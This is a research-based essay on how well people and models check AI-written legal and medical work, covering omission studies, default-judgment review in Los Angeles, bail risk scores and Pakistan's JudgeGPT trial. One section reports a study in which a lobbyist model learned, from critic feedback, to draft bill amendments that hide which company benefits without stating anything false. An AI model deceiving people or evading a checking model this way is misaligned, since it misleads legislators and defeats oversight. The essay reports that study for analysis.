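Medicine has larger studies of a similar task. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of 565 notes that three commercial AI products wrote from 142 medical consultations. Of these notes, 31.3% had at least one confirmed failure, and the largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. In three earlier human audits, omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors.

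The number of omissions found depends heavily on how an omission is defined. In *One note in three* (2026), the full account of the 565-note check, a panel of reviewers confirmed only 6.1% of 1,284 suspected omissions. The panel counted a fact as recorded if it appeared anywhere in the note, even outside the section where a doctor would look for it. By that standard, a legal summary that mentioned the claimant's phone call under "correspondence" but not under "reasons for delay" would count as complete, although a hurried official could easily miss the call.

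### Wording that hides who benefits

A bill can mislead its readers without containing a false statement. Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents*, later retitled *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying*. They matched 936 short US congressional bills with companies that each bill might affect, producing 4,439 bill-company pairs.

For each pair, one model played a lobbyist and drafted an amendment to help the company without revealing that the company would benefit. A second model, the critic, ranked 4 to 12 companies by how much the amendment would help them. If the critic ranked the lobbyist's company first, it explained why, and the lobbyist used the explanation to rewrite the amendment, up to twice.

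In one illustration, the first draft directed research money to cardiovascular disease, the main business of the invented "Happyheart Corp." The rewritten version instead funded regenerative medicine, which also treats heart disease, so the company could still benefit but the connection was less obvious. A reviewer checking for false statements would find none in either version.

The critic identified the right company in 43% to 84% of first drafts, depending on the model. After two rewrites, these rates fell by 14 to 42 percentage points. The largest fall, from about 84% to 41%, occurred when Qwen 72B was both drafter and critic. Most of the benefit to the company remained. An automated check found 96.1% of the intended benefits in Qwen 72B's first drafts and 83.5% after the rewrites, and people who checked a sample largely agreed with its judgments.

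Each trial ended as soon as the critic failed, so chance alone would have lowered the detection rate over three rounds. If each rewrite by Qwen 72B had been a new draft with the same 84% chance of detection, the critic would have succeeded in all three rounds about 59% of the time (0.84^3). It actually did so 41% of the time, which suggests that the feedback helped Qwen avoid detection.

The experiment does not show how often people would be fooled, because all the critics were models, most of them small by current standards. Unlike the critic, a legislator's adviser may know who asked for an amendment. But the critic had a short list of suspects, and a random guess would have been right about 21% of the time. A real reviewer has no such list, may not suspect anything, and may have hundreds of pages to read. A lobbyist with access to the same checking model as the legislature could also test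 drafts against it before submitting an amendment.

### Citations to exact passages

One aid for checking a long document is a link from each statement to the passage that supports it. Judges who use AI told Wu that most of their tools link to the laws and cases they cite. These links make each check faster, provided that the reader opens them and reads the passages carefully.

A link shows that a passage exists, but the passage may not support the statement or may no longer be good law. Some statements have no link. In the 2024 study, Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. The researchers suspected that the tool was designed to hide citations to cases flagged as bad law, which would leave readers without links for the statements most likely to be false.

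Links also do little to expose a changed definition. In the invented regulation, a statement that misleading official advice is good cause would correctly link to section 40, but the changed definition is in section 2, where the words "or by phone" would be missing.

### Comparison with the previous text

Comparison software marks every word that differs between two versions, so it would show the deletion in section 2. It is better suited to this job than a language model. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 test, AbsenceBench, in which models received an original document and an edited version side by side. The models scored between 86.2% and 99.5% at finding insertions, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. Their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when they had to find deletions.

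But comparison software would not mark section 40, because the section's wording is the same even though its effect has changed, so the reviewer still has to trace the definition through the document. The software also doesn't show mistakes that were already in the old version, and a new ruling usually has no old version to compare it with.

### A second model as critic

A second model can check a draft before a person reads it. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of recent decisions by New York's highest court, along with 3,396 short claims about them. Overall, the models accepted as supported 4.3% of the claims that contradicted a decision and 15.4% of the claims that the decision didn't address. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted 3.7% of the unaddressed claims, but it had also helped to prepare the test.

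Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, for example by majority vote. This would probably catch more errors, but fewer than the calculation for two independent reviewers implies. At least three of the seven models misjudged 290 claims, and all seven misjudged eight of them. If the models had made mistakes independently at their measured rates, at least three would have misjudged only about 50 claims, and there would almost certainly have been none that all seven misjudged.

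Some of the shared mistakes are debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision gave only the number of the statute. The answer key marked the claim as unsupported, but models often accepted it based on outside knowledge of what the statute covers, and a lawyer might do the same.

Liu and colleagues tested whether models with access to legal databases and web search could find errors planted in excerpts from briefs. GPT-5 found the most:

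| Planted error | What a reviewer has to do | Share that GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | Search for it | More than 80% |
| Case name and reference do not match | Look up the reference | More than 80% |
| Wrong page number | Find the right page | 52.8% |
| One or two words changed in a quotation | Compare it word for word | 95.2% |
| False account of what the court decided | Read and understand the ruling | 83.2% |

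Page numbers were hard to check partly because many are available only in commercial databases. Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong, so a reviewer would have to dismiss about three false alarms for every two real errors. Claude Opus 4.8, working in the coding tool Claude Code, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of the passages it flagged were wrong.

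The excerpts typically contained two citations, and GPT-5 still reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of them. A brief with 1,000 citations would be much harder to check.

All of these errors were present in the text. To compare such errors with omissions, Fox and colleagues removed one fact from each of 293 medical notes and added or altered something in 202 others. They tried eight ways of having a model check the notes against the transcripts. The model scored the faulty note below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. The Korean test *TriBench-Ko* found a similar weakness in legal material.

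Rewording the instructions and having models vote did not make omissions reliably detectable. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the more sensitive version of this method still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, along with 6.2% of the correct notes. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians found omissions about as often as other errors, so people may be better suited to finding omissions.

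An official could use the same method on the late appeal. Before opening the AI's summary, she would read the claimant's letter and note the sister's illness, the phone call and the claimant's poor English, then look for each in the summary. But this means reading the whole letter, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Summaries as a checking aid

A summary can help a legislator decide which parts of a long bill to read closely, but it is a poor way to check the wording. The sentence "Claimants who appeal late because of misleading official advice have good cause" would accurately summarize the invented regulation both before and after the deletion. Most readers would assume that advice includes phone calls, since the summary omits the definition. A second model comparing the summary with section 40 would probably approve it.

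A reviewer could instead ask a model to list everyone the old regulation covered but the new one does not. If the list includes people who got advice by phone, she can read sections 2 and 40 together to confirm that they lost coverage. If the list omits them, she probably won't notice unless she already knows that claimants often phone the agency.

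## Experiments on people who review AI work

A court that has someone check AI drafts hopes to end up with fewer wrong decisions. The reviewer can reduce the number by correcting wrong drafts, but she can also increase it by changing drafts that were right. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct drafts that she spoils. The error rate that remains is:

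e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose e is 5%, c is 40% and f is 1%. Of 1,000 drafts, 50 are wrong, and the reviewer corrects 20 of them, which leaves 30. She also introduces errors into 1% of the 950 correct drafts, which adds 9.5. The total is 39.5 wrong decisions out of 1,000, or 3.95%.

In this example, the review removes only about a fifth of the AI's errors. Whether the court should have used AI depends on how accurate its officials are without it. If an official working alone gets 8% of cases wrong, using the AI with a reviewer halves the errors. If she gets 3% wrong, it increases the errors, and the court has to decide whether the time saved is worth the extra mistakes.

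Spoiled drafts matter more as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the error rate after the same reviewer checks its drafts is 1.59%, so the court would make fewer mistakes by using the drafts unreviewed. A reviewer who spoils 1% of correct drafts reduces the total number of errors only by catching more than 19% of the AI's errors when it is wrong 5% of the time, and more than 99% when it is wrong 1% of the time.

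The formula treats all errors as equally serious. It can count errors only where there is a correct answer, so it does not apply to hard cases. The values of c and f have to come from experiments with people.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

When a person sued over a debt does not respond, the court can enter a default judgment, which usually gives the claimant what it asked for. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so in most cases only the court checks the claim. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, report that court staff review up to 30,000 default requests a year. The researchers estimate that the court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The average file has about 55 pages.

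The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts from lenders. Law students applied written guidelines to each file, taking 14.1 minutes on average, and the majority view of three students settled each point. The court should have refused 4% of the judgments, for example because the four-year time limit had passed or essential evidence was missing. It should have reduced the amount in 10% of cases and made the claimant amend its papers before granting judgment in 32%. If the 4% rate holds for all 30,000 requests, the court enters about 1,200 judgments a year that it should refuse.

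In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough for refusal, but the court refused none of the 92 on the grounds audited. The people who made these mistakes were working without AI, which is the comparison the formula requires.

Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant with GPT-4.1, one of the models that failed the Polish judgment-writing examination. Here the model had the much narrower task of assessing whether the file met each requirement, such as whether a sworn statement supported the date of the last payment. The system retrieves the relevant pages, and the model picks out quotations and tables from them. Software then looks for each one in the original file and discards any it cannot find. The model writes its recommendation from the remaining excerpts, with links to the highlighted passages. This check guards against invented quotations, but not against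 omissions that occur when the system fails to retrieve a page.

To test the assistant, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and divided them at random into two groups. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Both groups worked through the same checklist of seven requirements, but only one group saw the assistant's recommendations.

With the assistant, the students' average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, a relative gain of 6.0%. They were also 25.9% faster, saving 12.8 seconds per requirement. The assistant did about equally well when the researchers replaced defendants' names with names that suggested a different race or gender.

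| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Valid sworn statement | 97% | 98% | 99% |
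| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The students gained most on the first three requirements, where they had to search many pages for a particular fact. Confirming a date that someone else has found is quicker than finding it.

On the date of last payment, the assistant mostly helped debt buyers with valid papers, which accuracy alone does not show. Students without it found about 29 of 32 defects but also rejected about 42 sound claims, while students with it found about 31 defects and rejected about 23 sound claims. Defendants gained more on the amounts requested, where students caught about 11 of 18 excessive requests without the assistant and about 17 with it. For defects that should have led to refusal, students caught about eight of 11 without it and about nine with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups missed half of the six defects in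 the chain of ownership.

Even the students without AI refused most of the claims that deserved refusal, while the court had refused none in its sample. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, so a court could probably get part of the improvement without AI. Reviewing 30,000 files at the auditors' pace of 14.1 minutes each would take about 5,000 more hours a year than the court spends now, or roughly three full-time employees. Worledge and colleagues agree that hiring more reviewers would help, but point out that the number of collection cases is rising.

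### When the assistant was wrong

The students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes. To see whether its advice had misled them, Worledge and colleagues checked how the other group, which never saw the advice, had decided the same points. That group tended to get slightly more of these points right, so some students with the assistant had accepted wrong recommendations on points they would probably have got right alone. This happened in only a few cases per requirement, but across several requirements, and the researchers conclude that over-reliance is hard to eliminate.

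The correct recommendations that students rejected are just as important. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant was wrong 7.3% of the time and the students who used it were wrong 6.3% of the time. If the students had caught exactly half of its errors and rejected no correct recommendations, they would have been wrong only about 3.7% of the time. To reach 6.3%, they must also have rejected about 3% of the correct recommendations. They caught more than half of the errors, so the true figure is probably a little higher.

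For every 1,000 recommendations, the students corrected about 37 errors and introduced about 27 new ones. They did slightly worse than the assistant alone at judging whether the amount requested matched the complaint. Overall, students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the assistant improved the students' work, but only weak evidence that the students' review improved the assistant's recommendations.

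Court staff may behave differently. They have handled hundreds of cases, so they may spot a wrong recommendation sooner, but they also have less time. Someone who uses a tool for months can come to trust it too much, or stop looking at it. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court to test this. The questions in this experiment were also mostly about what a document contains. Whether a claimant had good cause for a late appeal is a different kind of question, which a link to a passage in her letter does not settle.

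### Highlighting, summaries and drafts

The form of the help matters as well as its accuracy. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and asked them to find particular text and judge how good the complaint was. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw AI highlights in the complaint, some saw both, and some had no help.

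Highlighting made the students about 30% faster, with no measurable loss of quality. Summaries changed neither speed nor quality. Students who had both were faster than those with no help but slower than those with highlighting alone, perhaps because they also had to read the summary.

A highlight takes the reader to the original words, but a summary restates them, so she still has to check it. The links in the Los Angeles assistant work similarly to highlights. However, a one-sentence summary of a single complaint saves little reading, and summaries of files with hundreds of pages could have a larger effect, good or bad. Two of the researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which used the AI model commercially.

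Some kinds of highlighting speed up review more than others. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. When the software highlighted the words that had most influenced the summary, the average check took 83 seconds instead of 148. When it highlighted the words that also appeared in the summary, they saved no time. The employees said the first kind also made them trust the summaries more. That trust is useful if the summaries are good, but the employees may have saved time partly by checking less.

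In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) had law students (59, according to Worledge and colleagues) complete realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Graders marked the results without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster on every task, but it improved the quality of their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality did improve, the weakest students gained the most.

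An experienced judge may therefore gain less in quality than a student would. She may also be better at noticing what is wrong with a draft, but this experiment did not measure that skill because only the finished work was graded. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

### Risk scores in a real court

Judges have taken part in field trials of simpler advice. Researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. It is a set of scores that estimate whether an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The scores depend on nine factors, including the person's age and criminal history. A fixed formula combines the scores with local policy to produce a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit.

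Chance determined whether the judge at a bail hearing received the scores and the recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases:

| | Judge did not see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Score recommended cash bail, judge chose release | 20.7% | 17.1% |
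| Score recommended release, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The second column can't be interpreted without the first, because the judge agreed with the score 70% of the time even without seeing it. Seeing the score raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points, to roughly three times out of four. It also barely changed how often the judge demanded cash bail, from about 25% of cases to 26%.

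Measuring whether the decisions got better is harder, because when the judge demands bail, nobody can observe how the defendant would have behaved if released without it. Random assignment solves part of this problem, since it should give both groups about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. If the judge released more of these people without bail in one group, she must have demanded bail needlessly from fewer of them. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

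Seeing the score made no significant difference to the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Following the score automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it recommended bail for too many people who would not have offended. Replacing the judge with a language model would also have produced worse decisions.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, also found little overall effect, but it found tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. A tool can shift decisions between groups even if it leaves the average unchanged. However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the later analyses found no effect on error rates for either sex.

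A second trial of the same scores, in Polk County, Iowa, had a different result. Nielsen and colleagues report that judges changed their decisions significantly, ordering release without payment more often but also setting high bail more often. New offences did not change, and there were signs that more people missed their court dates.

The design of a trial can affect how judges respond. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's response to a score as depending partly on which cases the experimenters assign scores to. For instance, a judge who sees scores in half of her cases may learn from them and apply the lesson to the rest, which would make the scores look less influential than they are. So the Dane County result is good evidence about that tool in that court, but it does not show that judges generally resist advice.

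### Reassuring or disappointing

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who reviewed this research, call its findings both comforting and disappointing. Judges often overrule the scores, which is reassuring to anyone worried about automation bias but disappointing to anyone who hoped the tools would improve decisions. In a study of sentencing in Virginia that they cite, the influence of the recommendations fell over time, whereas growing dependence would have increased it.

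Which reading is right depends on whether the judges were right to disagree with the score. In Dane County the score did worse than the judge, so ignoring it probably did little harm. Ignoring a better tool could do more harm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a well-designed algorithm for bail decisions could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, people who received algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

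Judges also differ in how well they override an algorithm. A study of 62 judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges seemed to respond to relevant details in the file, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. In Virginia, judges departed from the recommendations in favour of young defendants and against Black ones. An average override rate combines all of these judges, so a court has to check whether its reviewers' changes were correct to know whether they add anything.

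This evidence is a poor guide to how judges would treat AI drafts. A risk score is a single number on a subject judges have their own views on, and ignoring it takes no effort. A draft refusal of the late benefits appeal contains selected facts, a precedent and finished reasons. An official who disagrees with it has to go back to the file and write a new decision, but if she agrees she only has to sign. That gives her a reason to accept a draft even if she would have ignored a score.

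### Seeing an answer before forming a view

A draft also reaches the official before she has made up her mind, so it may anchor her judgment. UXmatters' *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026) describes the classic experiment, in which people spun a wheel and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65, although everyone knew the number was random.

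Judges are susceptible to anchoring too. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* mentions a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges that found the effect, and later research in which irrelevant numbers distorted damages and sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite research on real cases that used errors in calculating recommended sentences to study the recommendation's influence. The anchor in all of these studies was a number, which pulls an estimate up or down. A draft could also affect which facts a reader looks for and which questions she thinks to ask.

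Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that an AI draft is an especially strong anchor because it looks like something a lawyer would write. This is plausible, but Martin does not test it. The Los Angeles study comes closer to a test, because the students saw a recommendation and an explanation before they answered. They did slightly worse on the points where the recommendation was wrong, which is consistent with anchoring, but they answered one narrow question at a time. A proper test would be to give judges the same file, randomly show them a draft for one side, a draft for the other, or no draft, and compare their rulings.

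Much of the other research on automation bias comes from aviation and medicine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite it to show that workload and personal thinking style affect how people respond to advice, which probably holds for judges as well. Worledge and colleagues cite research, including a study of clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Legal drafts consist largely of written reasons, so the effect of those reasons on reviewers is worth testing carefully.

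The rates at which pilots or doctors miss errors are less useful to a court. A pilot can often compare a warning with other instruments, and a doctor may see within days that a treatment has failed. An official who wrongly refuses a late appeal may never find out, especially if the claimant does not appeal again. But she usually has the whole file and more time than a pilot in an emergency. These differences could make legal reviewers better or worse at catching errors, so a court cannot assume that a value of c measured in a hospital applies to its own reviewers.

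An official can avoid anchoring on the draft by reading the file and noting her own decision before she opens the draft. Redoing the work independently loses most of the time the draft would save. She can also anchor on her own early decision. In the experiment with Polish criminal cases, people who gave a provisional rating halfway through the evidence were more affected by the order of the evidence. The official should read the whole file before deciding, and treat a disagreement with the draft as a reason to recheck both answers.

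### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

Many governments respond to these risks by requiring human oversight. Green (2021), who also ran the laboratory experiment with Chen, examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people often cannot do what the policies ask. They accept wrong recommendations, and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the decision worse. The second flaw follows from the first. Requiring human review makes a faulty tool look safe enough to use, so the agency adopts it without fixing it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

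The experiments only partly support the first claim. The Los Angeles students caught most of the assistant's errors, so people are sometimes capable of oversight. But they had training, a checklist, links to the evidence and ten minutes per case. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes a 2025 comment on spam filtering in which Green explains that oversight fails because reviewers have many cases to get through on a tight schedule. The Los Angeles attorneys, who had four minutes per case, fit that description.

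His claim about harmful overrides also has some support. The students appear to have wrongly overridden about 3% of the correct recommendations, which cancelled most of the benefit of their corrections. The Dane County trial is evidence against the claim, since the judge's frequent disagreements with the score probably prevented mistakes. A policy that only tells reviewers to use their own judgment, or to beware of automation bias, would give them the same instruction in both situations.

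Experiments on individual reviewers cannot test the second claim, which is about how institutions behave, but the audit gives a reason to take it seriously. In Los Angeles, qualified people checked every default request, but they failed to stop all six claims in the sample that they should have refused. Anyone reading the court's procedures might still have thought defendants were well protected. If the court had been using an AI system at the time, the same four-minute check would have counted as human oversight.

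Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision at all and to give empirical evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process.

Meeting these requirements could delay useful tools while people go on making mistakes without them. In Los Angeles, each year of delay could mean more judgments against people whose debts were too old to collect. But agencies can meet much of the first requirement while the old procedure is still running, by giving some reviewers the tool and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who work without it. The planned study at the Los Angeles court could provide this kind of evidence, because it will follow the court's own reviews over a year.

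## Trials, use and mistakes in courts

The students who reviewed default judgments had no backlog or waiting litigants, but a trial in Pakistan has tested AI with working judges. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, gave trial judges a chatbot called JudgeGPT and recorded its use from March 2024 to May 2026. The trial covered 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of the country's trial judges. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, so even a modest gain in speed could matter there.

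### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge types a question, software searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes by keyword and gives the model the ten passages that match best. The model answers with footnotes that link to those passages. It has hidden instructions to cite only the cases it has received. This should reduce fabrications, but a keyword search can miss a precedent that uses different words, and a judge can't tell from the footnotes that it is missing.

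The researchers assigned the judges to three groups at random:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Prompts per judge after 40 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | More than 200 |
| Tool and general training | 180 | Yes | Law and technology in general | Fewer than 50 |
| General training only | 182 | No | Law and technology in general | None |

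Judges who took a targeted course on JudgeGPT went on to use it at least four times as much as judges who had the same tool but took only a general course. Both courses had six online lectures and home assignments. In the targeted course, judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT and learned to check its answers against the sources. A court that buys licences without teaching judges how to use the tool may therefore get little use out of it.

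Even trained judges used JudgeGPT less over time. In March 2025, 692 of 1,326 registered users logged in at least once, but in May 2026 only 234 of 1,531 did. Some may have moved to other chatbots, which were already common. In the group without JudgeGPT, 55% of the judges who answered a follow-up survey reported using AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever judges could find for themselves, and gives little evidence of how they would work without AI.

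### Where the 6.3% comes from

The best-known result of the trial is that courts with more JudgeGPT users closed more cases. Pakistan publishes the number of closed cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers could not compare individual judges with and without the tool. Instead, they calculated the share of each district's judges who had received JudgeGPT and the targeted course in March 2024, and checked whether districts with a higher share closed more cases that year than expected from their own past and the national trend.

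They estimate that a district would close 9,239 extra cases a year if every judge had the tool and the course. In the median district, about 20% of judges had both, which implies 1,848 extra cases (9,239 × 0.20), or 6.3% of the 29,200 cases an average district closes in a year.

The 6.3% applies to the tool and the targeted course together, and nobody yet knows whether either would have had the same effect alone. The figure does not come from comparing the three groups in the table, because the statistics end in 2024 and the two groups with general training did not start until February 2025.

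The comparison between districts is also less random than the assignment of judges. According to the trial's registered plan, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges signed up for the first round. A random draw gave 487 of them the tool at once and made the other 492 wait until September, but the number of volunteers in each district was not random. A district with an energetic senior judge might have produced many volunteers and cleared its backlog faster anyway. Mehmood and colleagues allowed for the number of judges and vacancies, and found that more and less exposed districts looked similar before the trial. Comparing only districts with the same share of volunteers would be a stronger test.

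The effect is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of a district's judges raised its total by 6.3%, each must have closed about 32% more cases (6.3 / 20). Yet in the first six months, registered users sent fewer than 30 prompts a month on average, and by August 2024 only 206 of 507 were logging in. Judges who joined in September may account for part of the increase, since they probably came from many of the same districts. The judges with the tool did not report longer hours or heavier workloads.

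The study's summary statistics also give 48, without explanation, as the highest share of treated judges in any district, although a share cannot exceed 1. This may be a labelling mistake, but the estimate of 1,848 cases depends on how the researchers scaled that variable. The total number of cases closed in Pakistan rose by half between 2023 and 2024, from 3.3 million to almost 5 million, so the researchers are looking for a small effect among much larger changes.

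The trial is reasonable evidence that JudgeGPT did not slow the courts down, and it suggests that the tool sped them up. The 6.3% figure is provisional, and so is the claim that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saved about $38.50. That claim is based on the same estimate and leaves out the cost of developing the tool and supporting its users.

### Whether the decisions were right

A court can close more cases by deciding them carelessly, so the number of closed cases doesn't measure whether its rulings were right. The researchers checked appeals and the text of judgments for signs of carelessness.

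Appeals fell slightly in districts with more JudgeGPT users, by an estimated 0.17 or so per 1,000 closed cases at median exposure, from an average of 19.4. A drop that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08, before any correction for testing several outcomes), so the safest reading is that appeals did not noticeably increase.

That is weak evidence that the rulings were right, because about 98% of closed cases led to no appeal of the kind counted here. People appeal when they think they can win and can afford to try. Suppose an AI draft refuses the late benefits appeal in fluent prose and cites a real precedent. The claimant reads little English and has no lawyer, so she will probably give up even if the refusal is wrong. Polished reasons could also persuade people with good grounds for appeal that they have none, and then a fall in appeals would be a bad sign. The share of appeals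 that succeed would be more informative, but the researchers expect to wait several years for that figure because Pakistan's higher courts are slow.

The researchers had GPT-5-mini compare opinions that judges had submitted as part of their courses. Each comparison paired opinions the same judge had written before and after the training, without labels showing which was which. The model chose the later opinion as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for judges without JudgeGPT. The analysis covered only 259 judges, and a joint test of the two groups with JudgeGPT was not statistically significant (p = 0.19).

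Two Pakistani lawyers checked the grading on 90 pairs of opinions. Excluding ties, they agreed with each other 73% of the time and with GPT 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT was therefore about as good a guide to one lawyer's view as another lawyer would be, but neither was a very good guide.

There are other reasons for caution. The judges chose which opinions to submit. A model from OpenAI graded text that another OpenAI model had helped to write, and may have scored it higher for its style. Most importantly, neither the model nor the lawyers compared the opinions with the case files. An opinion that leaves out the claimant's phone call may well be clearer and shorter than one that deals with it.

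The researchers also scored the opinions for bias against women and in favour of Islam, and found no clear change. These scores are also based on wording, so they would miss a judge who treated women's claims more harshly in neutral language.

Senior judges could test correctness directly by deciding a random sample of the cases again from the full files, without knowing which of the original judges had JudgeGPT. This would be expensive, but a few hundred cases would give better evidence of correctness than the appeal rate of the whole country.

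### What the judges asked for

The records of what judges typed are more revealing, because few other studies show which tasks officials give to AI. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT to explain law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the substance and wanted help with the text, such as correcting the grammar of an order.

In roughly another fifth, judges asked the model to do all or much of the judging. They gave it the facts and asked what the decision should be, or had it write an opinion without telling it what to conclude. One judge asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail. Another described two brothers' dispute over their late father's business and asked how the case should end.

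Officially, JudgeGPT was an assistant and judges kept all authority to decide, but in practice these judges were asking it for recommendations. The researchers had a model sort the conversations using only the judges' messages, so the results do not show how often a judge followed the advice. A judge who asks about bail after making up her mind is using the tool as a check, but it may anchor her decision if she asks first.

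The targeted course changed these habits somewhat. Judges who took it asked fewer open-ended legal questions, which the course had warned were likely to produce fabrications, and used the tool more to improve and summarise text. The course treated both uses as low-risk. That is fair for correcting grammar, but it understates the risk of summarising, where the main danger is an omission that checking the footnotes would not reveal.

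### How often American judges use AI

The United States has a survey but no comparable trial. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Of those, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one daily or weekly, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*.

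Few of them used it to write or decide anything. LawNext, a legal technology news site, gives these figures:

| Task | Judges who used AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Summarising text or audio | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

In a sample of this size, 1.8% is two judges, and the survey did not establish what they meant by using AI to "make decisions".

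The published margin of error of about nine percentage points accounts only for chance in who was sampled, not for the 390 judges who never replied. The true share of AI users in the sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of those judges used AI, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but judges with strong views about AI may have been more inclined to reply, and some may have been reluctant to admit using it, even in confidence.

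Judges may also not know how their own chambers use AI. In the survey, 39.8% reported that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, compared with 30% who did so themselves. One judge was not certain whether the staff used AI at all. Another described a law clerk who had written a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. The AI cited 11 cases, ten of which were fake.

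Rules varied between chambers. About a third of the judges permitted AI, 20.4% prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. Nearly half said their court administration had provided no training. If the Pakistani result on training also applies in the United States, American courts are leaving judges to develop their own habits in using AI.

### Tools that draft rulings

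Some state courts have gone further than most federal judges and bought software that drafts rulings. Half a dozen civil judges in Los Angeles County are testing one such tool, Learned Hand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. The tool condenses hundreds of pages of motions and can draft a tentative ruling using samples of the judge's own writing. A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that the judge may change after hearing the parties. The pilot costs a little over $300,000 and runs into early 2027.

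The court requires judges to review and edit each draft before they adopt it. The software also has a built-in check, Deep Verify, which compares every sentence of a draft with the sources it cites and gives the judge links to them. Shlomo Klapper, the company's founder, says this lets judges verify the draft themselves.

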